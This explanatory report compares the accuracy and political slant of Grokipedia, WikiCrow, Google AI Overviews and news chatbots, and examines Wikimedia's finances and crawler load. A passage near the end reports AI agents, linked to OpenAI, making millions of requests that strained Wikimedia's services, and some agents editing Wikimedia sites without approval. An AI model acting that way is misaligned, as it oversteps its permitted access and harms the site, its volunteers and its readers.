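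Bill Adair, a Duke University journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. Only seven seemed to be fabrications by Grok, such as an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and, by his account, no errors. At Grokipedia's rate of one error per 175 words, an article of that length would contain about four, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

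Grokipedia also had another article, titled "Bill Adair", with so many errors that Adair gave up counting them. It merged him with a baseball player who died in 2002, crediting the professor with 19 years in the minor leagues, a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox and, later, a Pulitzer Prize.

Adair knows the facts of his life better than any outside expert, but he knew which encyclopedia each article came from, and he is only one subject. He is also a harder subject than most, because he shares his name with another man who has a biography.

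*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) comes closest to a large-scale check of Grokipedia's claims. For 1,000 heavily edited subjects, a language model extracted up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia article and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. The model classified 79.1% of the claims as supported by Wikipedia, 1.8% as contradicted and 19.1% as neither. Comparing the claims with a selection of other websites instead gave 73.4%, 1.7% and 24.9%.

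If Wikipedia is right wherever the two conflict, between 1.8% and 20.9% of Grokipedia's claims are false, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are false. This range is too wide to be very useful, and the claims Grok added to Wikipedia's are the most likely to be unsettled. The error rate in Adair's article probably falls within this range. If a claim takes about 20 words, the article's 5,600 words contain 280 claims, and 32 errors would be 11%.

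The 1.8% is also uncertain. A person rechecked 99 of the model's judgments, 33 of each kind, and put only 24 claims in the "contradicted" group, so the person agreed with at most 24 of the model's 33 "contradicted" judgments. Saeed and Razniewski also have a competing encyclopedia to promote, which a small OpenAI model wrote from memory and which did somewhat better than Grokipedia in the same comparison. They did not score Wikipedia, so their figures can't show whether it is more accurate than Grokipedia.

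### Which way Grokipedia leans

In their Dublin study, Yasseri and Mohammadi measured the political slant of the news outlets that articles cite, using a public dataset that places each outlet between left and right. In articles that Grokipedia had heavily rewritten, the most-cited outlets averaged 31% to the left on Wikipedia and 25% to the left on Grokipedia, on a scale that runs to 100% in either direction. Grokipedia had thus moved to the right but still cited mostly left-leaning news. Articles that stayed close to Wikipedia showed almost no shift.

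This difference is modest, and it is weak evidence of slant in the text itself, since an article can take a date from a left-leaning newspaper without adopting its politics. The most affected subjects are politics, history and religion in the early version of the study, but religion, history, and literature and art in Mehdizadeh and colleagues' summary of the published version.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the text of American politicians' biographies on both sites, 1,162 in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's "lean" is the average difference between the two.

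One example is the Ohio governor Mike DeWine, who signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly. Grokipedia begins the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program's estimate of the probability that the author is conservative rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The whole article on DeWine has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, which is typical for a Republican.

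The February results differ sharply by party:

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies that lean further right on Grokipedia | 89% | 53% |
| Change in probability that the author supports conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in probability that the author supports liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |

Grok's biographies of Democrats contain more liberal and more conservative language than Wikipedia's, and the two cancel out on average. Its biographies of Republicans add only conservative language. Rewriting many articles in March 2026 did not change this pattern. Across all 98,013 biographies, not just those of Democrats and Republicans, the average political shift was close to zero.

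Koch and Posztos then compared the shift with how conservatively 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress. They used a standard score that is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives, and found

$$\text{shift} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{voting score}$$

Lean is 0.18 further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia for a conservative with a voting score of 0.5, and 0.05 further left for a liberal with a score of −0.5. The difference is zero at a score of about −0.3, so lean is slightly further right on Grokipedia for moderate Democrats and further left for strongly liberal ones. Lean rises about twice as steeply with the voting score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

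Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. They suggest the model may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The steeper slope supports this, but the stretch is uneven. Although the two politicians in the example are equally far from the middle of the voting scale, the conservative moves almost four times as far as the liberal. That midpoint may not be the true political centre, but the figures fit a stretch plus a shift to the right as well as they fit a stretch alone.

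Musk's political spending seems to have made little difference to the biographies. His campaign fund, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans, and their biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races where it didn't spend money. The margin of error allows for an extra shift of up to 0.072, so Grokipedia may still slightly favour Musk's candidates.

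More fundamentally, the program can't distinguish taking a side from describing a politician's positions at length. An article that lists more conservative votes will look more conservative, which may be why Wikipedia's lean also rises with the voting score. Greater length alone probably doesn't explain the steeper slope, because it was still about twice as steep in the third of pairs closest in length.

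Vlahos and colleagues tried to measure neutrality directly. They had four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rate Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. The scale ran from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Together, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, though Grok's ratings of the two differed only slightly (an average of 0.42 points against 0.38).

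The models applied very different thresholds for bias. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Researchers have also found that most such models lean left, and nobody has compared these ratings with human ratings. Still, Grok would be the model least expected to rate Grokipedia poorly. In a test of 100 pairs, removing Wikipedia's definition of neutrality from the instructions changed few of the ratings.

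To see whom the bias favoured, Vlahos and colleagues compared the ratings with experts' descriptions of each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. For each standard deviation a party was further right on economics, the rating of the Grokipedia article was 0.22 points higher.

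These results fit Koch and Posztos's party figures better than they fit the idea that Grok supports everyone equally. They also help put the anecdotes in context. According to the Cornell study, Grokipedia dwelt on controversies in its articles on Keir Starmer and the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, both on the left. Hadad and colleagues found, in a sample of introductions, that Grokipedia's articles on American politics were generally more flattering than Wikipedia's and gave less attention to conflict.

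### Whether Wikipedia leans left

All of these comparisons measure Grokipedia against Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia leans left, part of Grokipedia's shift to the right could be a correction, as Musk intended.

There is decent evidence that Wikipedia leans somewhat to the left. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. Their own ratings show Wikipedia favouring politicians whose parties support gay rights and immigration. Its editors are also disproportionately young, white, male and Western. In the Trinity College Dublin piece *Grokipedia*, Yasseri accepts that Musk is right about the bias but expects the AI alternative to be, at best, no better.

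A negative tone can be fair, because some politicians have done more that deserves criticism than others, and a test of tone can't distinguish fair criticism from bias. Nor can it tell whether a flattering tone on Grokipedia is deserved.

The best evidence on the other side concerns the size of the slant and how editing changes it. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu reported in 2012 that many Wikipedia articles on American politics were slanted, but that the amount and direction changed over time. In 2018 they compared Wikipedia with Britannica and found that Wikipedia's language was closer to the Democrats', but that articles volunteers had revised more often were less biased. This suggests that arguments like those over the Haymarket article slowly remove some of the slant.

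In the ratings by language models, Wikipedia's lean was also much weaker than Grokipedia's. Politicians two standard steps apart on gay rights differ by about 0.15 points on Wikipedia, while those that far apart on economics differ by 0.44 on Grokipedia. The politicians' views explained 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings and 22% in Grokipedia's. Musk's complaint about Wikipedia therefore has some basis, but on this evidence Grokipedia, his intended remedy, is more slanted.

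### What Grokipedia does better

Adair would give Grokipedia's prose a D. One article explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. But he thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, because Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites, adds context that Wikipedia lacks, and can bring balance to articles that need it. The Wikipedia article about him is accurate, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays important ones and contains no criticism of his work. Counting false statements alone would not reveal these faults in either encyclopedia.

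In an example from the Cornell study, Wikipedia covers the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David in one very long sentence that lists her films, while Grokipedia has a readable summary followed by a table of her roles.

Editors could use such articles as leads, as long as they check each detail and write the text themselves. They may already be doing something like this. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart got more page views and more human edits after Grokipedia's launch. Editing grew most where the two versions differed most. Perhaps volunteers were borrowing Grok's findings or responding to claims in Grokipedia. But the articles Grok rewrote most were about contentious people, who also attract more editing whenever they are in the news.

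## AI-written science articles and AI search answers checked against sources

In 2024, researchers at FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, ran a blinded test of WikiCrow, their system for writing encyclopedia articles about human genes. They mixed its statements with statements from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, and experts checked them all against the cited sources. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cited sources supported WikiCrow's statements more often. This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI-written reference can be more accurate than a human-curated one, though it covers only one rather favourable subject. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on Grokipedia.

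### Search first, then write

A chatbot working from memory writes a plausible sentence and may then attach a reference that looks right. A retrieval-based writer finds the sources first and writes from them. FutureHouse built WikiCrow on a retrieval system called PaperQA2, which answers a question about a gene roughly as follows:

1. It turns the question into keywords and searches for scientific papers.
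2. It cuts the papers into passages and ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the question.
3. A language model reads the top 30 or so, summarises what each one contributes to the answer, and scores its relevance.
4. If the system has found too little, it can try other keywords, or follow citations to and from the useful papers.
5. A model drafts an answer from the best 5 to 15 summaries and cites the papers they came from. The system can examine this draft and go back to searching before it settles on a final answer.

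WikiCrow runs separate PaperQA2 queries on a gene's structure, function, interactions and role in disease, then adds an overview and joins the parts into an article.

Without the third step, PaperQA2 answered significantly fewer test questions correctly. But when Skarlinski and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-3.5, for this step, the results were worse than with no summaries.

The test had 248 multiple-choice questions, each about an obscure finding in the body of a recent paper. Skarlinski and colleagues also gave questions to people who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. These people had about a week and full internet access, and their pay depended on their results. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the people. But it declined to answer 22% of the questions, so it answered about the same share of the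 whole test correctly as they did (66.0% against 67.7%).

### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

WikiCrow wrote articles on 240 genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. The experts graded 375 statements from the two sets without knowing which set each came from. After Skarlinski and colleagues set aside 35 invalid ones, the results were:

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements counted | 171 | 169 |
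| Cited, and the source supports the statement | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited, but the source does not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Part of the gap in missing citations may arise because Wikipedia editors sometimes use one reference at the end of a paragraph to cover the whole paragraph. That would not explain the gap in statements whose cited source doesn't support them.

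A statement can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it, so Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the unsupported statements by cause. Some were probably right, but their references were too broad or belonged elsewhere in the article. WikiCrow had 10 of these and Wikipedia 16, a difference that could be due to chance. Others contradicted their sources or went beyond them. WikiCrow had 12 of these (7% of its statements) and Wikipedia 26 (15%). WikiCrow's developers did this sorting themselves, so it is weaker evidence than the blinded grades.

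The grades also show only whether a paper supports a statement, and papers can be wrong. The same team built a second system, ContraCrow, to find published findings that contradict one another. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, it found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. For example, a 2010 paper linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer to longer survival, but a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival, so an article that cited either one alone would pass WikiCrow's test.

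Genes suit the method well. Every article answers the same four questions, the answers are in scientific papers, and few people have a political or commercial reason to slant them. Human-written articles are also fairly weak competition, because most genes interest few volunteers. Each article took WikiCrow about eight minutes and $4.48 to write. At that price, articles on all roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes would cost about $90,000.

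The cited source did not support the claim in 14% of WikiCrow's cited statements. The share was far higher in most of the flagged student articles that Wiki Education checked. The subjects and tests differ, but WikiCrow reads a source before citing it, which presumably explains much of the difference.

### Newer writers and automatic judges

AI models have improved a lot since 2024, so a new version of WikiCrow would probably do better. But several later tests of AI-written encyclopedia text have used automatic scoring instead of expert review.

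*Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) includes results for STORM, an earlier retrieval-based writer. In one collection, about two-thirds of STORM's citations supported the text, according to automatic checks. The human-written articles have no comparable figure because some of their links no longer worked. STORM's articles were more than six times as long as the human ones (1,647 words against 249), yet mentioned only about 20% of the names and other specific things in them. A low score on that measure can mean that the two writers chose different material, not that one chose badly.

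*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compares some of Wikipedia's best articles with articles by "deep research" agents, which search the web at length before writing. A language model judges each pair on criteria drawn from Wikipedia's policies and must pick a winner on every criterion, even if the articles are equally good. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also uses a model as judge. It tested a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, which wrote a section of an article given only the article's title and the section heading. Training raised the writing model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0. This result is weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 could do with a library of sources.

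Volunteers can also check the output before anyone else sees it. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) describes a trial in which a model suggested the short phrase that tells a reader what an article is about. Over a month and a half, 375 editors saw suggestions for 3,968 articles, and 256 of the editors published 2,125 suggestions. An editor can check such a phrase against the article on the same screen in seconds, while checking one of WikiCrow's articles would require an expert to consult many papers.

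### When Google shows an AI Overview, and what it cites

Most people encounter AI writing in everyday searches, where nobody checks the text before they read it. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending topics in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and saved every AI Overview that appeared, along with the pages it cited.

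Only 13.7% of the trending searches produced an AI Overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google tried to show one on about 42% of people's own searches. The kind of search probably explains most of the difference. Just over half of the trending searches were about sports, and many were only two words long. Two-word searches rarely triggered an Overview, while searches phrased as questions got one 64.7% of the time, and those beginning with "how" 84.3%. Google showed Overviews less often for politics (7.5%) than for health (26.6%) or science (39.9%).

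The typical Overview cited eight pages. Wikipedia supplied 4.4% of all citations, second only to YouTube. That is about 2,700 citations across 7,583 Overviews, so at most 35% of them cited Wikipedia.

Xu and colleagues rated the cited sites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those in the other results on the first page. But half of the links on the first page led to social media and similar sites, mostly below the results that people usually click. The top three results alone averaged 0.75, compared with 0.74 for the Overviews on the same searches. Many sites have no rating, so both comparisons are rough. An Overview seems to draw on sources about as credible as those a person would find by opening the first few links.

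### How many claims the cited pages support

Xu and colleagues had a language model (Grok 4.1 Fast) split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, either clearly or in looser terms. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the pages disagreed. One Overview, for example, stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

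Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. At the earlier stage, the model missed about one fact in six, so those facts went unchecked.

The 11.0% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high, because the researchers could not read the social media and video pages that many Overviews cited. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. That assumption seems too generous, because when a claim contradicts one cited page, a video that agrees with it would only show that the sources conflict. Assuming that the unreadable pages supported only the claims that no readable page mentioned gives about 6.7%. Some of the remaining claims are weather readings and school closures that were right when Google showed them but had changed by the time the researchers fetched the page.

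Support was highest for health, at 94.8% of claims, and was also above average for politics and science. Google may apply stricter rules to subjects where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Correct answers with the wrong links

Oumi, which sells tools for building and checking AI models, found much worse figures for the same product in a test for The New York Times. It ran 4,326 factual questions through Google. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

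Although the answers became more accurate, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that about 54% of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported in the first round, and about 40% in the second (Oumi gives 39%). One possible reason is that a stronger model can answer more questions from its training, then cites pages that only partly support those answers.

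Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. The main reason may be that Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi checked claims against that passage only, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. For example, if an Overview gives a museum's founding date but links to a passage about its opening hours, and the date appears two paragraphs further down, the date fails Oumi's test but passes the other. Oumi's test better reflects what a hurried reader would see after clicking.

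Google objected that the questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches. The second objection is fair because the question set, SimpleQA, includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the 91% may understate how often Overviews answer ordinary questions correctly. The errors seem less damaging, because Gemini's scores on the original set and a corrected version differ by only about three percentage points. Oumi also had an interest in the result, because it advertised Oumi's own checking model. Oumi describes a human check of that model on a sample of only 25 Overviews.

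### AI assistants on the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check AI assistants' answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem. The most common of these problems involved sources (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

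Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. None of the other three assistants exceeded 24%. All four were within a few points of one another on accuracy. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems, because an assistant that found nothing suitable might credit the broadcaster anyway.

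Out-of-date information was a common fault. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope in some of their answers, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

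The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants may have improved more than this, because the first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones. But the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, and the questions were not all the same.

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other groups have tested newer assistants, with mixed results. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections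 had a factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on breaking news that found large differences between regions and much less reliable answers to flawed questions.

The most favourable result comes from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions built on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly pushed back against such falsehoods and did better than ordinary search results. AI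 summaries at the top of search pages did less well than the chatbots but still pushed back more often than not.

### Why the results differ so much

| Test | Subject | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Human genes | The cited source supports the statement | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | The cited pages support the claim | 89% |
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | The linked passage supports the claim | 67% |
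| Oumi | Hard factual questions | The main answer is correct | 91% |
| EBU | News | The answer has no significant problem | 55% |

Some of the spread comes from counting whole answers instead of single claims. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 89% of claims in AI Overviews had support, but 58% of the Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The Overviews had about 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, 78% of the Overviews would contain an unsupported one. The actual share was lower because the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the Overviews.

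The systems also differed in how often they declined to answer. PaperQA2 declined more than a fifth of its questions. The news assistants refused 0.5% of theirs, although they were dealing with events that were still changing. A death toll may change within a week, unlike the contents of a scientific paper on a gene.

Most of these figures also lack a human score for comparison. Without WikiCrow's results alongside it, the finding that sources support only 61.5% of the statements in Wikipedia's gene articles would look very bad. The EBU's journalists did not grade a mixture of AI answers and human news reports blind, and some of the human reports would surely have had significant problems too. The Decoder similarly argues that the useful question about Google's AI Overviews is whether people end up with more correct information than they would have without them. NPR's test begins to answer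 that question, but only for a narrow and unusual set of queries.

### Correct answers that leave no record

Even a correct AI answer usually lacks the public history that a Wikipedia article has. To study AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues had to build a program that ran the searches and saved the results, and Oumi had to take screenshots.

Google can also give different answers to the same search seconds apart, so two people may not read the same text, and there is no shared page to correct when one of them spots a mistake. In Oumi's test, an Overview gave 1987 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Even a correct Overview could have left out the disagreement. A reader who found the conflict on Wikipedia could fix the page or raise the matter on its talk page, and later readers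 would benefit.

Most people never look at a Wikipedia article's history or talk page, but they rely on the few who do. Those few can also help people who only read AI answers, because a correction on Wikipedia may reach the Overviews that cite it. Correcting an error first noticed in an Overview is harder, because the reader has to trace it to a source and fix it there, and few people click the links. Readers may also blame the source. In BBC research published alongside the EBU report, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

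Publishers of AI-written text can keep a public record of it, as FutureHouse did with WikiCrow. Anyone can download WikiCrow's articles, so a biologist who disagrees with a sentence about a gene can point to its exact wording. FutureHouse also published the experts' grades, though they cover fewer than one statement per article.

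## Who pays for Wikipedia when AI companies use it

Google's AI Overviews cite Wikipedia more often than any other site except YouTube, but they don't show its donation banners. The Wikimedia Foundation gets most of its money from donors, many of whom first give after seeing a banner on a Wikipedia page. AI answers can therefore reduce the foundation's income, and AI companies' crawlers raise its costs.

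About 7.7 million people gave money to the Wikimedia Foundation in the year to June 2024, according to its draft plan for 2026–27. The plan lists about 1.5 billion readers a month, using devices as a stand-in for people, so roughly one reader in 195 gave. The foundation's audited accounts for 2023–24 show $168.2 million in unrestricted contributions, or about $22 per donor. Large gifts raise that average, so the typical donor probably gave less.

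When the Foundation announced the 8% fall in page views, it warned that fewer visits might also mean fewer donors, 404 Media reported. In 2017, McMahon and colleagues wrote that banners brought in almost 60% of its revenue. If that is still true, and banner donations fall in proportion to page views, the Foundation would lose about $10 million a year (8% of 60% of its roughly $205 million annual revenue).

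The actual loss in donations may be smaller. Someone who only looks up a date is probably less likely to give than someone who reads for an hour, and monthly donors keep giving without seeing another banner. But the loss could grow over time if some of the visitors Wikipedia loses would have become regular donors.

### What the accounts show

Up to June 2025, the Foundation's income was rising:

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
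|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $185.4 million | about $205 million |
| Revenue from Wikimedia Enterprise | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Total assets at year end | $286.8 million | $310.8 million |
| Assets minus debts | $271.6 million | $296.6 million |

The first revenue figure comes from Impala's *Wikimedia Foundation Inc*, and the second adds the $20 million increase reported in Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*. The asset figures are from the tax return that the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) filed for the later year. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) calls that year's revenue a record. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for large companies, supplied about a quarter of the $20 million increase.

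These accounts end only a few months after the fall in page views began to show, so we can't tell from them whether AI has hurt donations. Slightly later figures from Germany, where Google started showing AI Overviews in early 2025, give a hint. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, passed €10.7 million to the Foundation in 2025, up from €9.7 million the year before. Giving doesn't seem to have collapsed there, although a stronger campaign could have made up for a smaller audience.

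The Foundation's wealth has also made its appeals unpopular with some readers. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes the reaction to a December 2026 banner that cited rising hardware costs. The tax return supports a somewhat lower figure than $328 million. In June 2025 the Foundation had enough, after debts, to cover about 20 months of spending at the 2023–24 rate of $178.6 million a year.

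The critics are right that Wikipedia is not about to shut down. Internet hosting costs only about $3.5 million a year, less than 2% of revenue, though that excludes the engineers who keep the site running. The separate Wikimedia Endowment, meant to support the projects if other income drops, received $11.9 million in donations in 2024–25. But large reserves don't stop hardware costs from rising, and they would not last long if donations fell sharply.

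### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

Most readers want the same popular pages. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, so a popular article usually reaches the reader without using the main servers. If 1,000 people each open one of the same 20 articles, the main servers may have to supply each article only once. A crawler that downloads 1,000 different articles, most of them obscure, adds the same number of page views but could send nearly all of its requests to the main servers.

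In April 2025 the Foundation reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, which is requests that could not be served from the nearby copies. A bot's page view was therefore almost three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. The Foundation also reported that downloads of images and other media were using 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024, mainly because of programs that collect material for AI training.

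Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) notes that Wikipedia easily handles a short burst of readers during a news event, but that constant requests from crawlers use up resources meant for readers and volunteers. The spare capacity needed for the next burst may already be in use.

AI agents brought a new kind of load in 2026. In October the Foundation reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, downloaded millions of pages, mostly from Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of questions to the Wikidata Query Service, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). This service searches Wikidata for any combination of facts a user asks for, such as every bridge built in a country before 1900. Stored answers to old questions are little help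 with new ones, so each new question takes real computing work.

The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) adds that half of all outside queries timed out and that six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The Foundation has not shown how much of the outage the agents caused, but its staff had to spend time tracing them. Some agents had also edited Wikimedia sites without approval, mostly in practice areas that ordinary readers never see.

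The Foundation now slows down certain scrapers, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). Datta's *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, a guide for The Signpost, lists the Foundation's next goals. It wants to automate its defences so that its engineers spend 50% less time fighting scrapers, and to keep enough spare capacity to serve popular images and videos to people without major incidents.

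Such limits work best on crawlers that identify themselves. Others can hide well, as did the bots that passed for Brazilian readers in 2025. A limit strict enough to stop them might also block researchers, or people who share an internet address with many others.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

Stack Overflow can charge AI developers for a licence to its data. Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone copy the text, even for profit, so Wikimedia Enterprise charges for delivering it instead.

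Paying customers of Wikimedia Enterprise get large amounts of data quickly, with a contract that guarantees the service. According to its 2024–25 annual report, the data also comes in a form programs can use directly, with tables and references already separated from the text. Two scores flag articles that need more references or whose references look unreliable. A company could build all this from Wikipedia's free downloads, but it would have to keep up with hundreds of thousands of edits a day and fix its software whenever a page's layout caused errors.

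Google became a customer in 2022. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* names five more AI companies, though the deals with Amazon and Meta already existed and had not been public. In 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation also announced partnerships with Firecrawl, which helps AI agents read websites, and Aligned AI, which is working on products for families. OpenAI is not among the companies named, but it could still be paying, because customers may remain anonymous.

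Enterprise had 13 commercial customers in June 2025, including some on trial and some that paid with services instead of money. Its revenue rose 148% from a year earlier to $8.3 million, or 4% of the Foundation's total. After expenses of $4.4 million, its profit was almost $3.9 million. Losses in the first three years reduced its total profit since January 2022 to $646,000.

This income helps, but it is less than the $10 million the Foundation would lose if banner income fell by 8%. Enterprise aimed to grow by at least 10% the following year, which would add about $0.8 million. The Foundation has capped Enterprise's share at 30% of total revenue so that most funding still comes from small donors. If other income stayed the same, Enterprise could grow tenfold, to about $84 million, before reaching the cap.

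For that to happen, many more AI companies would have to choose to pay. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026), Jimmy Wales urges them to "pay their fair share" because millions of requests cost money. That is a good reason to charge heavy users for the servers they use, but it doesn't justify a very large bill, because Enterprise already earns about seven times what it spends directly on providing the service. A fair payment for the volunteers' work would be much higher, but the licence gives the Foundation no right to demand one.

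The Foundation's best way to get heavy commercial users to pay is to slow their free access, and its plan includes moving more commercial bots to Enterprise. This should work better on search engines and chatbots that need the current version of an article than on developers training models, who can make do with an occasional free download. Those downloads also put far less strain on the servers than crawling.

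### The plan for a future with less search traffic

The Foundation says in its April 2026 draft plan that free traffic from Google is in "structural decline". It doesn't expect this traffic to come back, so it wants to find readers elsewhere and persuade more of them to return, edit or donate.

*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) also cites figures showing that visits from Google fell by 22% between 2022 and 2025, and that the share of Wikipedia's human traffic that came from search fell from 48% to 36%. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If other traffic had held steady, the drop in share would require search traffic to fall by 39%, so the figures probably come from different counts.

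Tarkowski and Valdelli also cite data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Google crawled 2 pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, 6 in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025. These figures are for the web in general, but they help explain why websites that once welcomed Google's crawler have become less happy with the exchange.

Some of the lost search traffic was within the Foundation's control. Wikimedia used to keep separate web addresses for phones. Around May 2024, Google appears to have changed how it indexed Wikipedia, and readers arriving from Google then had to wait while the site redirected them. According to Oltrepier and colleagues, nobody noticed for over a year. Removing the redirect made pages load 20% faster for these readers.

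The effect was larger on Wikimedia Commons. Google had found only half of the site's 140 million pages, and had dropped 20 million of those because of the redirect. After engineers fixed the problem in June 2025, visits to Commons from Google rose for eleven weeks and eventually doubled. It is unclear whether Wikipedia lost many readers because of the old addresses, but probably not all of the decline was "structural."

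The plan's figure for Wikipedia's dependence on Google also looks high. The plan says nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google, but a Wikimedia engineer put Google's share of incoming page views at 60%.

Datta lists targets for the year to June 2027, including these:

- Page views from Google should drop by less than 10% by the end of December 2026.
- New sign-ups for recurring donations should rise by at least 8%.
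- Promotion on the mobile site should lead to 4 million new installations of Wikipedia's apps.
- At least four companies should agree to feature Wikimedia content prominently and with proper credit.

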